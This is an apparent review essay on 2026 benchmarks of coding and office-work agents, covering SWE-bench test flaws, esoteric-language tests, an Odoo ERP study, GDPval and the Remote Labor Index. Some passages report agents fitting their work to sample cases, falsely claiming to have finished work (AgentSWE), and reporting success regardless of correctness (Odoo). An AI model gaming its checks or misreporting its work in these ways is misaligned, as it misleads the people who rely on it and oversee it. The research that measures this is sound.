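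Real instructions always leave something out. *TestJack* (2026) compares this to customers who never mention the features they take for granted, and notes that omissions do no harm when writer and reader share a background. Agents can often fill such gaps by studying the surrounding code, as a good programmer would, but they cannot work out the exact wording of a message when several wordings would be equally sensible. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) gives an example from Django in which the task is to mark an old feature as outdated, but the tests check for one particular warning text.

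Dan and colleagues, a team drawn largely from Scale AI, paid 23 engineers to spend 404 hours on the public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro. In 141 of the 731 tasks, or 19%, the main defect was that the tests required something the instructions did not state. In one task, agents followed the instruction to use a folder's name for an application and reported "Sample.app". The test required "Sample", because the original developer had removed the ending without saying so.

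The team repaired 119 of these tasks, mostly by adding the missing detail. It accepted an engineer's edit only after a second engineer, who had seen neither the original instructions nor the solution, solved the task from the new text. The team dropped the other 22, along with 67 tasks that had different faults. It also blocked agents' web access and removed the fixes from the projects' stored histories. On the remaining 642 tasks, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4%, and the weakest of the 11 systems tested solved 87.2%.

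The rise from 80.3% can't all be attributed to the repairs, because some of the models are newer and the team discarded 89 troublesome tasks. Blocking web access also doesn't stop a model from using solutions it saw in training. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) adds that spelling out requirements changes what a benchmark measures, since resolving a raw bug report is a different task from following a curated specification. Still, scores this high suggest that flaws in the tasks caused many of the earlier failures.

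Aggarwal and Hu tested the effect of strict requirements more directly. They had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol review each task's description and tests, and flagged the task if both models predicted that the tests would reject some reasonable fix. They checked this method on 206 tasks whose quality was already known from human reviews and agents' results. It caught 89% of the bad tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the good ones. The table compares their counts with those of the other reviews.

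| Benchmark | Reviewers | Faults counted | Share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | OpenAI's engineers (138 tasks reviewed) | Any serious flaw | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Aggarwal and Hu's two models | Too-strict tests | 23% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI's agents and a researcher (286 reviewed) | Any serious flaw | 27.4% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | OpenAI's engineers (286 reviewed) | Any serious flaw | 34.1% |
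| SWE-Bench Pro | Aggarwal and Hu's two models | Too-strict tests | 35% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Dan and colleagues' engineers | Unstated requirements, as the main defect | 19% |

*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports another audit of the whole public set and calls 15% to 24% of its tasks unsolvable. The reviewers evidently disagree about how much ambiguity is reasonable, but none found the problem to be rare.

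The thirty best agents on SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 88% of the unflagged tasks and 31% of the flagged ones. The flagged tasks might simply have been harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen the tests for those tasks, removing only requirements that the task descriptions did not specify. The loosened tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept the original fix. The researchers then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the requested change, and 61% passed.

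Loosening any test lets more patches pass, so as a control, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude loosen tests that neither model had flagged. On those tests, 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of these came from five tasks. In four of them, the patches the researchers inspected fixed the reported problem but missed a closely related case, so the original tests had correctly rejected them. Some of the 61% are presumably wrong in the same way. If all of them were correct, each of the thirty agents would gain 33 to 60 tasks out of 500, or up to 12 percentage points. That is the most that strict tests could have lowered their scores on these patches.

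Weak tests have the opposite effect, inflating scores by accepting incorrect patches. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) wrote additional tests for SWE-bench Verified and applied them to 11,041 patches that the original tests had accepted from thirty leading agents. The new tests rejected 2,184 patches, or about one in five. That is about 73 tasks per agent, more than agents seem to lose to overly strict tests, although the new tests may themselves reject some correct patches. The top agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, moving it from first place to fifth.

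A project may reject a patch even if it works. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers reviewed agents' patches and would have rejected many that passed the benchmark. (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) METR notes that the comparison is hard on the agents, because they had a single attempt, while human programmers usually revise their work after feedback. It recommends treating benchmarks as one piece of evidence about real-world ability, not as decisive.

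### An audit trail for leaderboards

Ganhotra proposes that anyone who publishes a ranking follow the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the publisher did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. The publisher would also give a separate score for any cleaner subset of tasks. A buyer who saw "70% on SWE-bench Verified" would also learn how much of that figure came from tasks with sound tests.

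Companies already disclose a little of this. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it mentioned evidence of memorisation in a note beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score, and Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 had a similar footnote. Ganhotra objects that the companies still publish the scores, and that OpenAI released the conclusions of its two audits without saying which tasks it had judged broken. He would apply the rule to companies' private benchmarks as well. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on an internal programming test, but it didn't describe the tasks or give results for competitors' models, so nobody outside the company can check the score or tell whether OpenAI chose the test because GPT-5.5 did well on it.

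The proposed public list of the details that hidden tests require would also serve as an answer key, and it may end up in the next model's training data. Zhang and colleagues faced a similar problem with GSM1k. They kept their questions private but committed to publishing all of them by a fixed date, or sooner if open models reached 95%. They recommended that later benchmarks do the same, which would let outsiders check the questions once the scores no longer depended on keeping them secret.

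## How well do coding agents handle codebases and languages new to them?

The surest way to keep published fixes out of a programming test is to write tasks that nobody has solved in public, as several benchmarks from 2026 do. Others also change the kind of work or the programming language, so the tasks are less like the work that developers probably trained their agents on.

### New tasks in public projects

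In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues asked engineers to write change requests for software projects they knew well. The engineers could not reuse a bug that somebody had already fixed in public. The resulting 100 tasks come from 87 open-source projects in 11 programming languages. The median request is 148 words, but the median solution changes 471 lines of code.

The team keeps 76 of the 100 tasks private. It also compared all 100 with nearly 500,000 task records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates, although some tasks concern the same part of a project as a public task.

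Each task has its own grading program, which gives partial credit. The author's solution had to score 100% and the unchanged code 0%. For 35 tasks, the grader also had to accept a second valid solution, which guards against the overly strict tests that spoiled earlier benchmarks. An agent's score is capped if it misses an essential requirement, and can be zero if it does something a project would never accept, such as editing the existing tests.

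| Model | Average score | Attempts with full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | 26.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | 23.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | 8.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 40.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 33.5% | 1.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 32.5% | 3.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 32.2% | 1.0% |

Each model attempted each task five times, in a common harness rather than a product such as Claude Code. The difference between the top two models is not statistically significant. The team discarded and reran attempts that hit the limit on steps or output, including 27 by Opus 5.5. Counting those 27 as zeros would lower its average by roughly 3 points, which is most of its lead over Astra.

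These scores don't show how much the novelty of the tasks lowered the models' performance, because the team deliberately chose tasks that current models find hard. DeepSWE, another 2026 benchmark, is a useful comparison. It has 113 original tasks from 91 projects, and an agent either passes or fails each one. Vrdoljak and colleagues report that four models score between 71.4% and 72.3% on it. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, earned full credit in only 3% of its attempts on ExpertCrowd-SWE.

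Both benchmarks use original tasks, so novelty is unlikely to explain that difference. The choice of hard tasks and the stricter grading are more likely causes. Unless DeepSWE's tasks have leaked since their release, agents that solve more than 70% of them are doing much more than recalling published fixes.

Nearly all the projects in ExpertCrowd-SWE are public, and Vrdoljak and colleagues acknowledge that models have probably trained on them. This makes the tasks new items in a familiar environment, one of the three grades of novelty.

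There is less evidence about unfamiliar codebases, but the drops in score so far look moderate. In the SchrodingerRepo experiment, four models scored 6 to 14 points lower on disguised versions of well-known projects than on the originals. When SWE-Bench Pro launched, the two best models scored 5 to 8 points lower on start-ups' private code than on public code.

ExpertCrowd-SWE also shows that the best agents are uneven, so a high average score is a poor guide to whether an agent will manage a particular new task. The task scores of Opus 5.5 and Astra had a correlation of only 0.42 and differed by at least 40 points on 14 tasks. On a task about cancelling queued jobs, Opus 5.5 scored zero in all five attempts, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash averaged 75.6%.

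### Explaining, testing and reorganising code

Most programming benchmarks test agents on fixing bugs or adding features. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) tests three other kinds of work in 18 open-source projects: answering questions about how a program behaves (124 tasks), writing tests for existing code (90 tasks), and refactoring, which means reorganising code without changing what it does (70 tasks).

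The tests that an agent writes must pass on the working program and fail after the evaluators disable the part those tests are meant to check. A language model also grades all three kinds of work against expert-written checklists, and an agent passes only if it satisfies every essential item.

| Agent | Questions | Writing tests | Refactoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in Codex | 40.8% | 44.4% | 44.3% |
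| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 40.3% | 38.5% | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 16.0% | 31.2% | 33.8% |
| GLM 5 in a minimal harness | 20.5% | 28.7% | 24.2% |

The two leading agents each did about equally well at all three kinds of work, but Gemini did half as well at answering questions as at the other two. All these models are at least one generation old.

The scores are lower than the 70% to 80% that similar models reached on SWE-bench Verified, but much of the difference comes from stricter grading. A question has 10.5 checklist items on average, and an answer must satisfy all of them to count as correct. An agent with a 92% chance of satisfying each item, independently of the others, would answer only about 42% of the questions correctly.

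In one task, the agent had to explain why an email service sometimes sent replies to the wrong user. GPT-5.4 set up a database, created two contacts with the same reply address and showed messages going to the wrong user. It failed the task because it never tried an address that didn't match any contact.

The results for refactoring are similar. On tests alone, every model the evaluators compared in the minimal harness would have passed 60% to 80% of the tasks. The checklists lowered those figures by 15 to 40 percentage points, often because the agent had left old code in place or moved only part of what it should have moved. Agents can evidently do unfamiliar kinds of programming work, but they often leave it unfinished.

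Raghavendra and colleagues also compared the agents' tests and refactoring with the reference solutions and found no clear sign that the agents had memorised them. This is only weak evidence that the projects were unfamiliar to the agents, since an agent that knows a project well may still write an original solution.

*SWEeper-Bench* (2026) tests how well agents find unreported bugs in interactive software. The best of 15 agents, Grok 4.6 in the Cursor harness, passed 59% of the tasks, and nine agents passed fewer than half. Nearly every failure came from missing the bug, and the agents rarely broke anything that worked. Grok 4.6 outscored Claude Fable 5.1 here, although it was 14 points behind on ExpertCrowd-SWE. The harnesses differed, but the reversal suggests that the best agent for changing code may not be the best for finding its bugs.

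### Building for cases that nobody demonstrated

Customers usually order a program by describing it and giving an example or two, but the program must also handle everything else its users do. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can build such a program when it is itself an agent, such as one that translates scientific PDFs.

The benchmark has 25 tasks. In ten Creation tasks, the coding agent, called the builder, builds an agent from an empty folder. In ten Editing tasks, it adds features to an existing agent. In both, the builder gets a written requirement and two sample cases, and it can submit drafts to see how they score on the samples. The evaluators then run the finished agent on six unseen cases. These cases test only what the requirement states, including parts that the samples leave out. In five Optimization tasks, the builder tries to raise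 a working agent's score on an existing benchmark.

Only 11 of the 50 Creation attempts ended development with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the samples, and the agents they produced averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. The average for all 50 was 11.2, so the other 39 averaged about 11.6. A high score on the samples therefore did not predict a better agent.

The best builder in the Creation tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged 19.1. In the Editing tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5 shared the lead with 31.6.

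Some builders fitted their agents to the samples. In one Optimization task, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote an agent that looked for keywords and followed a prepared script for each type of task in the samples. The agent gained 59.4 points on the samples but lost 15.1 on the unseen cases. Many other failures had more basic causes. Of the 270 unseen Creation runs that Wang and colleagues traced, 58% failed outright, nearly all because the agent crashed or ran out of time.

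The builders' own reports were also sometimes wrong. In 6 of 42 final reports on Creation tasks, the builder claimed to have finished work that the records showed was unfinished.

Part of the drop from 90 to 9.9 occurs because the unseen cases test more of the requirement than the samples do. The Optimization tasks don't have this difference, because both sets of cases come from the same pool. On those tasks, the builders gained an average of 13.1 points on the sample cases and 1.8 on the unseen ones. Even this gap is somewhat too large, because the evaluators kept whichever version had scored best on the samples, and the best of several scores is partly luck.

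The results also vary widely between attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5 in three attempts at one Editing task, but in the main comparison each of the five builders made only one attempt per task. None of the five was a Claude model or GPT-6 Astra. When Wang and colleagues repeated the Creation tasks with more time per case and an extra requirement, the average score was still much higher on the samples (70.3) than on the unseen cases (31.5).

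*OWE-Bench* (2026) measures the same kind of gap on 26 engineering tasks, using the same scoring rule for cases that are visible to agents and cases that are hidden from them. Of 14 models, 13 scored 10 to 22 points higher on the visible cases. The other, Gemini 4 Argon, scored 35 points higher and was one of the newest models tested.

### Rare programming languages

For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 short, simple exercises, from adding two numbers to classic algorithms, and asked models to solve them in five esoteric languages, which programmers invent as jokes or puzzles. A Whitespace program consists of spaces, tabs and line breaks, and a Shakespeare program reads like a play. A Brainfuck program uses eight one-character commands to move along a row of memory cells and change their contents one step at a time. Befunge-98 arranges its commands on a grid, and Unlambda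 builds everything from a few basic functions.

All five languages can in principle express any program that Python can. The prompt included full documentation for the language, and a solution had to pass six tests to count.

Five models were tested: GPT-5.4, o4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2.5. The best ones solved every problem in Python and JavaScript, but the highest score in an esoteric language was 11.2%, or 9 of the 80 problems, which GPT-5.4 achieved in Befunge-98. In the esoteric languages, no model solved anything beyond the easiest quarter of the problems, and none solved any in Whitespace. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised scores by an average of only 0.8 points.

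The models had no tools in these tests. In some conditions, software ran their programs and showed them the errors, but they could revise their answer only five times. In March 2026, the EsoLang-Bench project page reported the first results with tools, in which Codex solved 13.8% of the Brainfuck problems.

The results changed completely within three months. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) let coding agents edit files, run programs without limit and submit up to three answers per problem. Each agent worked through the 80 problems in order, so it could save useful code and reuse it. The researchers left out Unlambda because its interpreter, the software that runs programs in the language, was too slow.

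| Agent's model | SWE-bench Verified | Average over four esoteric languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.2% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.6% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.2% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 73.0% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.3% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 76.8% | 11.3% |

The six models score within 7 points of each other on SWE-bench Verified, according to their developers, but differ by as much as 88 points in the esoteric languages. Kimi K2.5 looks nearly as good as GPT-5.4 at fixing familiar Python projects but almost unable to work in an unfamiliar language. A company that uses its own internal programming language would learn little from the SWE-bench Verified scores.

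The strongest agents often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck code instead of writing it directly, though nothing in the prompt suggested this technique, called metaprogramming. On one problem, Opus 4.6 wrote 1,884 characters of Brainfuck by hand and failed, then wrote a Python generator that produced a working program of 24,500 characters. A generator can name memory cells and track their positions, which is very hard to do by hand over thousands of symbols.

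GPT-5.4's results in Brainfuck show how much each kind of help contributed.

| What GPT-5.4 could do | Problems solved, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Read the documentation and answer once | 2 |
| Revise up to five times after seeing the test results | 5 |
| Run programs freely, but write Brainfuck only by hand | 29 |
| Run programs freely and generate Brainfuck with other programs | 79 |

The first two rows come from Sharma and Chopra's tests and the last two from the later tests, which also differed in other ways. But all the tests used the same model, and the later ones hid the grading inputs that were visible in the second condition.

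### Lack of practice or lack of reasoning?

Sharma and Chopra presented EsoLang-Bench as a test of "genuine reasoning", but someone who writes poor Brainfuck may just lack practice. Few programmers could write a sorting program in it at the first attempt, and that wouldn't mean they can't reason. Sharma and Chopra did not test people for comparison, though one of them wrote solutions to most of the problems from the same documentation, but with an interpreter to check each attempt.

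They blame the low scores on scarce training data, and argue that the problems can't be too hard for AI systems that solve Olympiad mathematics, though the perfect scores in Python had already shown this. They don't consider a third possibility, that the languages are awkward to program in as well as rare.

In the later results, once agents could run their programs, the awkwardness of a language seems to have mattered more than its rarity. GitHub lists 2,028 projects under Brainfuck, compared with 125 under Whitespace, 86 under Befunge and 11 under Shakespeare. Yet five of the six agents had their lowest or joint-lowest score in Brainfuck, the most common of these languages.

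Resemblance to a known language also matters. *In-Context Learning for Esoteric Programming Languages*, a 2025 workshop paper, tested models on four other languages, including Pyth, which is based on Python. According to Sharma and Chopra, worked examples raised accuracy in Pyth from 16.7% to 30.8%, a much larger gain than for the five languages in their own tests.

The objection is largely right for GPT-5.4. The model could solve the problems and work out the rules of Brainfuck well enough to write a program that generates Brainfuck code. But it couldn't write long stretches of unfamiliar code without checking, and the original test mostly measured that ability.

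The objection is less convincing for the weaker agents, which had the same freedom to run programs and still failed. Sharma and colleagues gave them written advice to build a generator, but Sonnet 4.6 solved 12 of the 80 Brainfuck problems with or without it. When the researchers also supplied a small library of ready-made Python parts, containing no solutions, Sonnet solved 64. GPT-5.4 mini went from 5 to 53, but Haiku 4.5 only from 4 to 7. Sonnet and GPT-5.4 mini could evidently use such parts but had trouble building them. The experiment doesn't show whether that trouble came from a lack of practice or a lack of reasoning.

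It is also unclear how new these languages were to the models. All are public, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim the models had never seen them. A language invented after a model was trained would be a better test, and Sharma and Chopra plan to use some newly created languages in a private version of their benchmark.

### Which kinds of unfamiliarity cost most

No experiment has varied the task, codebase, kind of work and language while holding the models, difficulty and grading constant, so any ranking of their effects is rough. Strong agents appear to lose little on new tasks in public projects, and they lose some points on unfamiliar code. Attempts to work in an unfamiliar language almost always failed without an interpreter, but GPT-5.4 had little trouble once it had one. The largest losses with tools available were in AgentSWE, where the builders had to anticipate cases they had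 not been shown.

One possible reason is that an interpreter exposes a mistake in Brainfuck immediately, whereas a builder whose agent passes both sample cases gets no sign that the work is incomplete. The difficulty may therefore come less from novelty than from the lack of feedback. But feedback isn't always enough. In eight of ten Editing tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro received feedback during development about a requirement that its finished work still violated.

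The best coding agents are not narrow in the way AlphaGo is, because software work is varied. They can explain, test and reorganise a program, and learn to write code in a language they rarely encounter. But in all of these tasks the agent reads text files and issues commands, and it can usually run the result to see whether it works. The strongest agents succeeded in Brainfuck by turning the problem back into a Python one. That strategy also helps with a company's internal programming language, but it won't help much with negotiating a lease, where there is nothing to run. Skill across software is therefore not enough to make an agent wide-domain.

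## How far does their competence reach across ordinary work?

A lot of office work is done through software, although some tasks, such as negotiating a lease, can't be tested by running them. Accountants post entries to ledgers, recruiters update databases and analysts build spreadsheets. An agent that writes programs can in principle do all of these things, and when no suitable tool exists, it can write one. Someone with 300 receipts to sort by supplier doesn't need a receipt-sorting product, because the agent can write a single-use program for the job.

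People already use coding agents for work other than programming. In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?*, Ivanov, Rana and Prabhakaran (2026) mention users who have them prepare taxes and organise notes, and point out that Anthropic renamed its Claude Code development kit the "Agent SDK". This use doesn't show that the agents do such work well.

### Code as a general means of action

Early agents usually acted by choosing from a fixed set of tools. A banking agent might have one tool for reading a balance and another for transferring money. At each step, the model named a tool and filled in the details, in ordinary text or in JSON, a format for structured data. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had the model write a short Python program instead, a method they called CodeAct.

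Suppose an agent has to convert 50 invoices from euros to dollars and add up those above $1,000. If it calls one tool at a time, it needs at least 50 steps. Instead, it can write a program that loops through the invoices and does the whole task in one action.

The researchers tested 17 language models on 82 tasks in areas such as finance, travel planning and web browsing. Most tasks needed several tools, and the models had at most ten turns per task. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks when it called the tools in code, 53.7% in text and 52.4% in JSON. It averaged 5.5 turns with code, compared with more than 7.5 with the other formats. Twelve of the 17 models did at least as well with code as with either alternative. But none of the eight open models solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format, so code mainly helped models that could already solve a fair number.

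Code had a much smaller advantage on a simpler test in which each action called a single tool. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from loops and from passing one tool's result to another. The researchers supplied a set of ready-made tools for each area, so the experiment didn't test whether agents can manage without them. Each of the 82 tasks had one exact answer, which is unusual in office work.

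### Running a fictional company

Ivanov and his co-authors at the company Agentic Labs tested coding agents in a more realistic setting. They set up a fictional company in Odoo, an enterprise resource planning (ERP) system, which businesses use to record their sales, stock, manufacturing, purchases and staff. The fictional company had products, suppliers, price lists and delivery times.

The agent had only a command line, where it could write and run programs. It received a login for the database and basic examples of five kinds of Odoo record, but no full manual, so it had to work out how the rest of the system was organised. The company's records were new to the models, but Odoo probably wasn't, since much of its code is public.

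In one task, one customer needs 40 ergonomic chairs within 7 days and has $12,000, and another needs 30 within 10 days and has $9,000. The agent has to keep a gross margin of at least 25%, minimise purchasing costs and leave list prices unchanged. Both budgets come to $300 a chair, so even if the customers spend their full budgets, a chair can cost the company no more than $225.

Suppose 45 chairs are in stock and a new batch takes eight days to make. The first customer's order is urgent, so that customer must get 40 of the chairs in stock, and the second gets the other 5 plus 25 new ones. If the agent filled the second order first, it would have only 15 chairs left for the urgent one. The agent also has to confirm both sales, order the manufacturing and any parts, and link the records so that somebody can trace each purchase to the sale it serves.

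A separate program then checked the database to see whether the result met the constraints, the plan was the best available, the records were linked, and the agent had followed company policy.

On ten easy scenarios, such as creating an invoice or choosing the cheapest supplier, the agent consistently scored above 80% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers then tested Claude and GPT-5 on 20 scenarios of rising difficulty, and performance got much worse as the number of constraints grew. At medium difficulty, the plans usually worked but cost more than necessary. On the hardest scenarios, the agent stopped meeting the constraints and left more of its decisions undocumented. GPT-5's business plans were as good as Claude's or better, but it scored lower because it made more mistakes in its commands to Odoo.

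The researchers had to require five or more decisions under five or more constraints to make the scenarios hard enough. Some of these scenarios would be difficult for a person without a computer, so part of the decline may come from the size of the puzzle rather than unfamiliarity with business.

### Why the agent did not notice its mistakes

One company policy was to order only from American vendors. The agent understood this policy, but its program did not enforce it. The program searched each supplier's name for words such as "American", "Northern" or "Catalyst" instead of checking Odoo's field for the supplier's country. It would therefore accept a firm in Hanoi called American Steel and reject one in Cleveland called Ohio Fasteners.

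Ivanov and colleagues call this a lazy heuristic and describe two other ways in which the agent got the business wrong.

| Type of failure | What the agent did | What it saw afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Lazy heuristic | Judged suppliers' nationality by their names | A plausible list of suppliers |
| Hallucination | Looked for damp circuit boards in a fridge that didn't exist | No results, so it assumed that someone had thrown the boards away |
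| Ignored rule | Split up an employee's holiday, although policy required consecutive days | No objection from Odoo |

The fourth type, overconfidence, accompanied all of these. The agent almost always reported success, whether its solution was right or wrong.

This is because Odoo checks whether a command is valid but doesn't check the business decision behind it. If the agent misspells a field name, Odoo rejects the command with an error message, and the agent can correct it. But an order to a foreign supplier is a valid command. The American-only rule was in the agent's instructions but not in Odoo, so the software could not reject an order that broke it.

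Ivanov and colleagues suspect that training makes this worse. Models practise on programming tasks that count as solved when the program runs and passes its tests, so they may learn to treat any run without errors as a success. This is plausible, but the study didn't test it, and Odoo would have given the agent no warning however it had been trained.

An agent can create some of the missing feedback itself. For example, after placing its orders, it could list the country of every supplier it used. This works for rules that a database query can check, but checking whether a plan is the cheapest means solving much of the problem again. An agent with a mistaken belief, such as that there is a fridge, will also rely on that belief when it checks its work.

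Ivanov and colleagues tested only two models, both from 2025, on one business system with one simple harness. They call the results on simple tasks "near-human" but give no human scores. The study is therefore better evidence of how such agents fail than of how often current agents fail.

### Office work in 44 occupations

OpenAI's benchmark *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a much wider range of work. It includes 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. These occupations were chosen because they account for a large share of total wages and consist mostly of digital work. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the 1,320 tasks based on their own jobs. One task is to prepare a price quote for medical equipment, and another is to combine two investigators' reports on an insurance claim. Half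 of the tasks take an expert four hours or less, though a few take weeks.

The published results come from 220 of these tasks. For each task, experts in the occupation compared unlabeled work from a professional and a model, taking over an hour on average. They could sometimes guess which was which because Grok's work occasionally mentioned Grok by name.

In 2025, the experts judged the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. By February 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Epoch AI's review *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026).

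Artificial Analysis (2026) has since run GDPval tasks with newer models and found that GPT-6 Astra needs 24 turns per task and Claude Opus 5 needs 60. But its version of the benchmark ranks models against one another rather than against people, so it doesn't update the 74% figure.

The 74% may be somewhat too high as a measure of performance on new work. OpenAI published the requests and reference files for all 220 tasks, so later models may have trained on them. Brand and Burnham also found that about 5% of the tasks are set at a time that has since passed, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, so a model with web access can look up what happened.

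The tasks also come with unusually complete instructions. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the missing context.

Some of the work that lost these comparisons was still useful. A second group of experts reviewed the tasks that GPT-5 had lost. Their most common verdict was that its work was acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of ratings they preferred GPT-5's work. But they judged it bad or worse in about 29% of ratings, including about 3% for catastrophic errors such as a wrong diagnosis or advice to commit fraud.

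These errors mean that somebody has to check the work, which takes up much of the time saved. An expert needed 404 minutes on average to do one of the 220 tasks, and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes and won 39% of the time. If the expert redoes every task that GPT-5 doesn't win, the expected time is:

4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

The expert therefore works only 1.12 times as fast with GPT-5 as without it, although GPT-5 alone is 90 times as fast. With a win rate of 60% and the same review time, the expert would work about 1.5 times as fast. Even with a perfect model, the expert would work only about 3.6 times as fast if someone still reviewed all its work. The calculation underestimates the model's usefulness in one respect, since a real worker would often repair a flawed draft instead of starting again.

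### Whole freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on projects that freelancers had already completed, mostly for paying clients. The researchers paid freelancers an average of $41 for each sample of past work, including the client's brief, the input files and the finished product. The 240 projects cover 23 of the 64 categories on the freelance platform Upwork, including architecture, video, product design and data analysis. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200. The researchers keep 230 of the projects private to keep them out of AI training data.

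Three evaluators compare each agent's work with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The "automation rate" is the share of projects that pass.

At launch, no agent passed more than 2.5%. The work was poor in 45.6% of cases and incomplete in 35.7%. One agent delivered an 8-second video when the client had asked for 8 minutes, and another drew a house that looked different from one view to the next. The few successes included sound effects, logos, written reports and interactive charts.

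The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems because nearly all the work failed. Two evaluators who each passed a random 3% of the work would agree about 94% of the time. The actual evaluators also spent only 11.4 minutes per evaluation on average.

The best result has risen considerably since then. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from one of the two organisations that built the benchmark, gives these rates for mid-2026:

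| Model | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |

Better harnesses account for part of the increase. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and lacked much of the software they needed. The newer ones had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that criticised the first one's work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the others, because it costs more to run.

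The critic partly remedies the overconfidence seen in Odoo, since the Center for AI Safety found that agents rarely examine their own work critically. But a model can be a poor judge too. An automated judge that the Center tried passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, nearly three times as many as the human evaluators did. For one brief, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to produce an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, although its 3D model of the room was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file and look around in it to discover this.

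### Why the two results are so far apart

Brand and Burnham compared the two benchmarks with a third, APEX-Agents, which tests work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law. The scores are from February 2026.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time for a person | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Usual product | Office documents | Short written answers | Video, audio, designs and 3D models |
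| Files supplied | Only the relevant ones | Many irrelevant ones as well | Only the relevant ones |
| Judge | Human experts | Language model with a checklist | Human evaluators |
| Best score | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The freelance projects are much longer than the GDPval tasks, but length can't fully explain the difference in scores, because APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks and a score of only 30%. Its tasks were designed to be hard for models, and the cluttered folders may make them harder.

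The Remote Labor Index results also don't suggest that project length is the main obstacle. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they had taken people, success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. Each model had only 15 to 38 successes, so this comparison could easily miss a moderate trend.

The type of product probably matters more. Many projects failed because the agent could not check its own work, especially when that meant watching a video, walking through a building or playing a game. A language model can reread its own report or run a program to see whether it crashes, but it is much worse at detecting jerky animation or a robotic voice-over. Similarly, the agent in Odoo got no signal that something had gone wrong.

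A whole project also gives an agent more ways to fail. If a brief asks for a floor plan, three furniture layouts and a realistic picture, the client may reject the whole package because of one bad item. An agent that does each of the five items acceptably 80% of the time, independently of the others, would deliver an acceptable package only 33% of the time. GDPval tasks usually ask for a single file, so an agent with the same skill would do much better on them.

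### Task length in different kinds of work

METR's time horizon rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete. This works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for models. The Center for AI Safety accepts that this is true in areas such as coding, but concluded that the method fits its freelance projects poorly.

In GDPval, by contrast, the models' win rates were highest on tasks that took experts under two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The two findings are compatible. GDPval consists largely of research and writing, and within one kind of work a longer task gives a model more chances to make a mistake. When a benchmark mixes very different kinds of work, a task's length may predict a model's success less well than the skills the task needs. Most models still can't transcribe a piece of music, which a trained musician can do quickly, but a model can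 finish in minutes some digital artwork that would take a person hours.

A single time horizon therefore can't describe a general assistant across all its uses, because a model that can do eight-hour programming tasks may fail at a twenty-minute music task.

### Many fields with little testing in each

*OmniaBench* (Shen, Fu and colleagues, 2026), released in July, covers far more fields than the other tests, but in less depth. Its 354 fields of work and daily life were drawn from app stores, product documents and industry sources, and range from shopping and navigation to banking and healthcare. A language model generated simulated software and tasks for each field, and people checked and refined them. The main test set has 644 difficult tasks, fewer than two per field on average.

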